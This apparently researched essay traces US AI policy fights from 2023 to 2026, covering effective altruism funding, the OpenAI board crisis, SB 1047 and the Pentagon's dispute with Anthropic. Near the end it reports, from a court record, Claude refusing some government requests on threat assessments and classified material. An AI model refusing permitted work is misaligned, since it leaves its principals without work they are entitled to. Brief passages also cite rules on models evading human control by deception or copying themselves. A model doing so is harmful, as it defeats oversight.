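In late November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who had made a large donation of Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind more capable than ours, and he took the risk of extinction seriously.

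Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them. His examples include vaccines, air filtering that stops diseases from spreading, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what is true without a central authority deciding for them. Better defences would reduce the damage a hostile person or machine could do and weaken the case for putting one government or company in charge of AI.

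Buterin's proposal is the most useful of the accelerationist proposals for anyone unsure how dangerous AI is, because defences such as better vaccines are worth having either way. Andreessen had also called for defensive uses of AI, but he wants to speed up everything, whereas Buterin wants to favour defence over attack.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, and research on how a virus spreads can inform a vaccine or a weapon. Filters and secure software also probably would not be enough against an AI far more capable than people. Buterin seems to have shared that doubt. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in a crisis. His suggestion is closer to the pause letter than to Andreessen's position.

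### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

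Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's firing. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to the movement: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called effective altruism the directors' "religion" and said that its misapplication could have set back AI's benefits. Reports that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis added to the suspicion. The Independent presented the affair as a tension between growth and safety that had turned into a corporate fight. *Effective obfuscation*, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, says the affair also helped bring the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, and argues that both movements put a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses.

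The explanation was convenient for accelerationists, because it suggested that people who feared AI would wreck a successful company to slow it down. The evidence mostly points elsewhere:

- **The vote.** Toner and McCauley couldn't have removed Altman alone. They needed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. D'Angelo kept his seat after Altman returned.
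- **The interim chief executive.** Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed during the crisis, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.
- **The law firm.** WilmerHale investigated for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI reported its finding that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.
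- **The directors.** In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. According to her, the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.
- **Sutskever's memo.** In 2025 Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the other directors. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

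OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety had some bearing on the dismissal. But a director can object to being misled about safety checks without trying to stop the technology. Toner and WilmerHale disagree about how serious Altman's conduct was, but both attribute the dismissal to a loss of trust.

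Effective altruists bore some responsibility for the board, since Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had come with a seat on it. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded much of the field, concluded from the crisis that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary governance of this kind. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once the staff and Microsoft took his side.

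## Funded fellows, Biden's AI order and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Open Philanthropy was also funding people in Washington, and in the autumn of 2023 critics began shifting their attention from effective altruists' beliefs to what their money had bought.

### Horizon's fellows

In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The worry was that these fellows would steer Washington towards AI's long-term risks and away from present harms.

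The money and the placements are well documented. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants, so Lazzaro goes too far in describing the influence as covert. Still, a voter who called a senator's office about AI would have had no reason to know who was paying the adviser. The arrangement was legal, and scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s.

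Claims about what the fellows did with their positions are mostly inference. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to hold AI systems accountable, suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing regime because only a few well-funded companies could cope with one. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said, in a passage quoted by The New American, a right-wing magazine. Raji, a critic on the left, was making the same regulatory capture argument that Andreessen had made that summer. Proving it would require showing that the fellows promoted licensing and that they would not have done so without Open Philanthropy's funding. A fellow who already feared AI would probably have given the same advice regardless of who paid the salary.

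Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. This reasonably answers the charge of direct control, but it also confirms how close the two organisations were, and a funder can influence which fellows are selected by choosing the people who select them.

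### RAND and the drafting of Biden's order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In mid-December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government, had played a key role in it. The fullest public list of the connections is in a hostile letter that Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), sent to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz's main accusation was that the administration wanted AI rules in order to censor Americans, but his footnotes also cover the funding, the people involved and the drafting of the order.

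Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. It later gave $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he chose a policy training programme and a research fund (both grants are recorded in Open Philanthropy 2024). Matheny sat on Horizon's board. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a trustee, but according to Anthropic he had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. He was a trustee while RAND was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

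The two sides differ mainly about how much RAND contributed to drafting the order. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House. Politico reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts could all be true, since RAND's staff could have drafted text without its president taking part.

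Cruz added that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is good evidence that RAND and the White House wanted the same things, but weaker evidence about who persuaded whom, because an expert already advising on an order would recommend the same measures to Congress. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though their investment in Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

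Records published later suggest an older connection. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

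Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner, though critical of effective altruism, also concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. If so, the money didn't change Buchanan's opinions, but it may have helped make him prominent enough for the White House to want him, a subtler influence that is much harder to measure.

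### What the order required

Of the eight guiding principles in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), one is about safety and security, while others cover workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and competition. If effective altruists had captured the order, it would probably have dealt mostly with dangerous models and given little space to the left's concerns.

| Subject | What Biden ordered | Who had to act |
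|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Reports on training plans, protection of the finished model against theft, and results of safety tests | Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) |
| Competition | Action against collusion and against dominant firms that disadvantage rivals | Federal agencies |
| Workers | Studies of job loss; advice for employers on job quality, surveillance and pay | Federal agencies, mainly the Department of Labor |
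| Civil rights | Coordinated enforcement of discrimination law; a report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing; guidance on hiring by federal contractors | Federal agencies, mainly the Department of Justice and the Department of Labor |

Biden's order also addresses the concern about losing control of AI. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, and it required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. But other clauses cover biological weapons and hacking, which worry many people with no interest in longtermism.

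The right-hand column supports the left's criticism better than the length of each section does. The rules on dangerous models put a new duty directly on AI companies, while the sections on workers and civil rights mostly required officials to study problems and write guidance. After the Labor Department had written its advice for employers, agencies only had to consider encouraging its adoption.

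Part of the explanation is legal. Biden could demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, but he would have needed Congress to create new rights for workers. Discrimination laws also already applied to employers who used software. The duty on AI companies was fairly light, since they had to tell the government what they were doing but didn't need permission to do it, so the order did not create the licensing regime that Raji had feared.

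Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and ordered a review of everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

### Congress questions the research

On 14 December 2023, a day before Politico published its story about RAND, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, which planned to pay outside groups for research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) connects the letter to worry about RAND, though the summary published by the committee leaders does not name any recipient of the research money.

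The Science Committee leaders objected to the quality of AI safety research. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they wrote that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and lack the improvement that comes from answering expert critics. They also complained that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They asked NIST to brief them and to make awards openly and on scientific merit.

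This was a better criticism than most of those about money because it didn't depend on anyone's motives. Ahmed and her colleagues made a similar argument about the AI safety community the following year. The criticism also came with a remedy, since outside experts could judge RAND's proposal on its merits, regardless of RAND's reputation or its funding from Open Philanthropy. The members still wanted AI safety research to go ahead, but without being rushed.

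Three months later, staff at NIST reportedly threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead the institute's safety work, because they thought his links to effective altruism could compromise its objectivity. Tech Policy Press takes this from a VentureBeat article based on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected or how serious they were. When Christiano took the job, he gave up his position as a trustee of Anthropic's trust.

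### What SB 1047 would have done

The argument about influence then moved to California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make AI developers guard against catastrophic harm. The final version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from Biden's order, at a cost of over $100 million. Wiener said the largest models at the time had used about 10²⁵ operations, so the bill was written for models trained with roughly ten times as much computation.

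The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "critical harm" as one of three things, or something comparably grave:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from an AI that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it

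Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing how it would test for these harms. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The developer would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year. The bill would also have protected whistle-blowers, and it proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

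The attorney general could have sued for a penalty only if a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent danger to the public. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

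These terms were milder than the original ones. The spring version of the bill would have required a developer to determine that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, which may be impossible for a general-purpose model. The developer would also have had to certify its compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces successive summaries of the bill, in which a simple statement to the attorney general replaces the certificate and a nine-member board replaces the agency.

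The $100 million minimum was also new. Because it rose with inflation, the bill would still have applied only to developers who could spend that much on a single model, however cheap computing became.

### Supporters and opponents

Only one of the bill's three sponsors clearly belonged to the network that Politico had described. This was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that depended heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy. Another sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, had campaigned on both present and future harms. The third, Economic Security California Action, came from the economic left. Its parent organisation, co-founded by another Facebook founder, Chris Hughes, campaigns for a guaranteed income and against monopolies.

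The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, wanted the bill for reasons that had little to do with extinction. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed, and it supported CalCompute and a rule against price discrimination. The pricing rule, which mattered only to this sponsor, was dropped before the final version. After the bill failed, the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable. The sponsors' support for the same bill for different reasons is close to the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas had recommended.

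The bill had some other support from labour and the left, but not much. In the spring the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporting organisations, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, student societies and small technology companies. The list included one union body (a council of iron workers) and a California branch of the progressive network Indivisible, but no large civil rights organisation. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, later urged the governor to sign the bill. Hinton and Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

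The committee listed nine opponents, all business or trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Their source of funding was obvious, because trade associations get their money largely from the companies they represent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

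Most of the leading labs fought the bill, which weakens the theory that it was meant to protect them. A critic could reply that Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to effective altruist donors, was the exception. But Anthropic would have had to meet the same requirements as its rivals, so it is hard to see what advantage it would have gained over OpenAI or Google.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the reference entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

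In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) raised two main objections. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and would hold large models to the same strict standards for basic functions as for critical decisions.

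Neither objection is accelerationist. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention effective altruism or anyone's funding. Even the CalChamber (2024) statement thanking him called efforts to promote AI safety "critical".

The first objection is weak, because a law on large models doesn't prevent a second law on small ones, and a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties also fall on the largest developers, so either he changed his mind or this objection wasn't the main reason for his veto. The second objection is more serious, because a company that uses a large model to suggest recipes isn't doing anything dangerous. But the bill's duties fell on developers, and Gebru and Torres had pointed out that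 developers can't know in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model.

Newsom also pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. If the left's distraction argument were right, the bill on catastrophe should have passed and the others failed. The evidence is mixed, though, because AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision software, also failed to become law that year.

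### What a funding link can prove

A funding link can show *access*, meaning that the money got someone into policy discussions. It can support a claim of *agenda-setting* if grantees were the first to propose something that officials later adopted. It can reveal a *conflict of interest* if the funder or the adviser would gain from the advice. It can also show that people who agree are not independent, so ten think tanks with the same donor should count for less than ten independent ones.

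This test can't show that a claim is false. If an adviser would have called large models dangerous whatever the evidence, because a donor was paying for it, the adviser's opinion would be worthless as evidence. The models could still be dangerous, and any argument or test results the adviser offered would be as good as if someone else had produced them. The table applies the test to both sides.

| Who paid whom | Access | Agenda-setting | Conflict of interest |
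|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to Horizon | Fellows in Congress and agencies | Not shown | Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | Written drafts for section 4 | Likely, though the direction of influence is unclear | The same investment, and Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust |
| Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety | Co-sponsor of SB 1047 | Yes | The same investment, though the bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic |
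| Technology companies to trade associations | Formal opposition to SB 1047 | Possible, because Newsom used a similar argument | Some member companies would have had to comply |

The last row deserves as much suspicion as the others. In the spring, the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk, since smaller models could be much more dangerous. Newsom's first objection was nearly the same. If we applied Cruz's reasoning about RAND's six recommendations here, the similarity would show that industry shaped the veto. It may have, but the objection is obvious enough that Newsom could have thought of it himself.

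Chamber of Progress, which is funded by large technology companies, argued that SB 1047 would entrench those companies. Its funding is a good reason to check the claim, which is partly true. A startup could have spent up to $10 million adapting an existing large model without taking on a developer's duties, while a startup that spent $150 million on a large enough model of its own would have taken on all of those duties. That would have encouraged companies to build on the leaders' models. But a startup that spent less than $100 million on its own model would also have had no new duties, so only very well-funded challengers would have been affected.

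The Center for AI Safety's central claim was that the next generation of models might have dangerous new capabilities. Open Philanthropy's money doesn't bear on whether that was right. Testing the models was the way to find out, and the bill would mainly have required such testing.

Nobody has yet given a good answer to whether the money changed policy. Researchers could study this by comparing the bills later introduced by offices that received a Horizon fellow with those introduced by offices that applied but didn't get one. They could do the same for offices that hired staff from technology companies.

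## Critics of AI safety in the Trump administration, January 2025 to September 2026

In January 2025, some investors who had argued for accelerationism joined the Trump administration and continued to argue for it as officials. David Sacks became the president's adviser on AI and crypto, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior White House adviser on AI.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had covered both dangerous models and civil rights. Three days later he issued a new order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made America's "global AI dominance" the official aim. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered that aim, where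 the law allowed. The new order mentions neither extinction nor effective altruism.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Vance (2025) argued in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", though near the end he acknowledged that safety concerns matter, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*. The R Street Institute welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a vision of "permissionless innovation", a principle that its analyst Adam Thierer had promoted for years.

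Vance also repeated Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. He claimed that those who demand the strictest regulation very often already have a market advantage, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask who would benefit. That is a good question, but it applies equally to large companies that want to block rules, and Vance asked it only about those that want them. Most of the leading labs had fought SB 1047 the year before. By the summer, Microsoft and Meta had made a pause on state AI laws their top priority, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

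Some of Vance's speech sounded like the left's agenda. He promised American workers a "seat at the table", almost exactly what Britain's unions had asked for before Bletchley, though he also insisted that AI would never replace human beings. He wanted AI to be free from bias too, but he meant image generators that drew George Washington as a black man, whereas Crawford had meant software that wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals.

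### The vote on state laws

The administration's allies in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI by including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the amount at $500 million in new funds, while the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, warned that Cruz was holding the whole $42 billion programme hostage. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, supported the moratorium.

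Many Republicans opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Maria Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or feared for the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about state laws on privacy and children's safety online. According to Inside Privacy, she and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, but she then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it once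 he had lost.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had campaigned against the moratorium on his *War Room* show. He distrusts the technology billionaires around Trump and thinks they will put his audience out of work. He also dislikes transhumanism as much as Gebru and Torres do, and his show had a "transhumanism editor". That October he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, part of a campaign that Trump's AI adviser would later call a doomer plot.

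The vote is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists are behind state regulation. Anthropic and AI safety groups opposed the moratorium, but so did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own states' laws.

### Sacks's two charges

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

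Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, the company's chief executive pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that hurting startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

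Amodei's position is stronger under Yandle's test, which looks at a rule's details, because a company that wanted to crush startups would not have asked for them to be exempt. A weaker version of the charge is still plausible, since a law that makes companies publish a safety plan is least burdensome for a company that already has one. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, and it may have expected some advantage over careless rivals of its own size. That advantage would have been small, though, because Google and OpenAI had published similar plans.

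The claim that Anthropic was behind a "state regulatory frenzy" is much weaker. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposed. Anthropic could have been behind only a few of them, and the states' own study committees had hardly mentioned catastrophic risk.

Krishnan extended the attack to effective altruism. According to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Krishnan wrote that the movement and the "AI safety industrial complex" had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry about their lost influence. Gebru, who criticises the movement from the left, would probably have disagreed that they were allies. Krishnan also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" national laws through California. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei says he backed a Californian bill partly because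 most of the leading labs are there. But California's legislature debated the bill in public, a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter one.

Nearly everyone in the quarrel had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, owned a rival lab. Sacks had his own venture capital firm.

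Fox News had made a related charge against RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a few weeks earlier. A former defence official accused him of deliberately "inserting personnel" who shared his "AI-doomerism" into government. The best evidence was a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". The talk shows that he wanted effective altruists to take government jobs. Conservative lawyers have spent decades encouraging like-minded people to become judges and clerks, and few people on the right consider that sinister. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

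In November, Sacks made his second charge, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its billion dollars in funding. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Hardly any of the billion dollars went to either country. Canadians read American news, so the comparison isn't perfect, but something rich democracies have in common explains the gap better than American donors do.

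Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a simpler objection to Roytburg. He said most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, and are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the campaign was supposed to make Americans afraid of extinction, it mostly failed. Sacks could reply that the campaign made people generally uneasy about AI, and that this unease then turned into worry about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi found a hint of such spillover in their survey experiments, but far too little to explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

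### Discrimination law as "ideological bias"

After losing in the Senate, the administration tried an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December. A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so Trump used the order to put pressure on states. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their broadband money, a link the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override state ones, except on matters such as child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI.

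The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which deals with discrimination. It doesn't mention California's SB 53, the law that had caused the quarrel with Anthropic. Trump argued that Colorado's law might force models "to produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently. *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) reports that in the same month Sacks called such laws "ideological meddling".

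Smith describes a case where a ban on discrimination would have made software more truthful. Hospitals across the United States used an algorithm to decide which patients needed extra care, and it assigned black patients half as much as equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and hospitals had been spending less on black patients. Correcting the error would have nearly tripled the share of black patients who got extra help and made the software better at identifying who was ill. Other cases involve a trade-off. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that approves both equally often will make somewhat worse predictions. So Trump's worry that such a ban makes software less truthful is reasonable for some software, but it doesn't justify treating the whole subject as ideology.

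The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prepared by Sacks and Kratsios, followed on 20 March. Its four pages contain 27 recommendations to Congress, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The framework asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create a new AI regulator. States could not regulate AI development at all, which would presumably end SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They also could not penalise developers when someone else used a model to break the law.

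| Concern | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | National Policy Framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers must report training plans and safety tests | Regulators to consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Security agencies should understand frontier models; no state rules on development |
| Discrimination | Coordinated enforcement of existing law; guidance on hiring by federal contractors | Criticises Colorado's law | Nothing |
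| Workers | Studies of job loss; advice for employers | Nothing | Training, and studies of how AI changes tasks |

Smith objects that the framework leaves out algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental damage and adults' data privacy. She is right that it never mentions bias. A state's general law against discrimination might survive, because the White House promised to leave general laws alone, but a law written specifically for hiring software probably would not. Vance's promise to workers had shrunk to training courses and research.

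The Trump administration dismissed warnings about extinction, but it also gave less attention to AI bias. If the distraction argument were right, and such warnings had kept governments from acting on bias, it should have given more. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because the administration had its own reasons for disliking anti-discrimination rules, and a government that cared about both problems might still have to choose between them. But it does show that AI ethics doesn't automatically gain when AI safety loses. In 2023 Andreessen had listed both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as enemies, and his allies in office treated them much the same way.

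The White House did address some present harms, asking Congress to protect children from sexual exploitation and self-harm, older people from AI scams, and households from higher electricity bills. These are the harms that most bother Republican voters. Blackburn had published her own draft law two days earlier. According to Alston & Bird, it mostly matched the framework but differed on copyright, developers' liability and whether to repeal the law that protects websites from being sued over their users' posts.

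### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth $200 million. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In February 2026 he gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop the two restrictions or lose the contract.

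Anthropic refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select targets on their own and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the rhetoric of effective altruism as cover for trying to strong-arm the military.

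Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes this argument at greater length. It claims that effective altruists believe they can calculate the right answer to moral questions and are therefore entitled to overrule an elected government. It adds that Anthropic had just loosened its safety policy because of competition and had accepted investment from Qatar, so its principles seemed to apply only to the American military.

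The accusation of inconsistency is fair about the safety policy, but neither restriction has much to do with longtermism. People can object to mass surveillance without ever having thought about the far future, and civil liberties groups and AI ethics researchers have objected to it longest. The complaint about unelected executives is stronger, and is close to what Cremer and Kemp had written about donors. But a company that turns down a contract term isn't governing anyone, because the government can buy from another company.

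The Pentagon also worried that Claude might not work when needed. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Doubt about whether a tool will work is a good reason to stop using it, but it is harder to justify calling its maker a security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts over that label.

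Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

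The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader statute and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

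Lin's ruling remained in effect, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with it. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals court's decision did not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

### From safety to security

Trump's officials had always been willing to test AI for some dangers, as long as they could describe the work as security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre still had the job of checking models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. RAND, which Fox had portrayed as full of doomers, could truthfully reply that its research on AI evaluations and biosecurity served key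 parts of Trump's AI plan. The March framework also called for security agencies that could understand the most capable models and plan for the risks.

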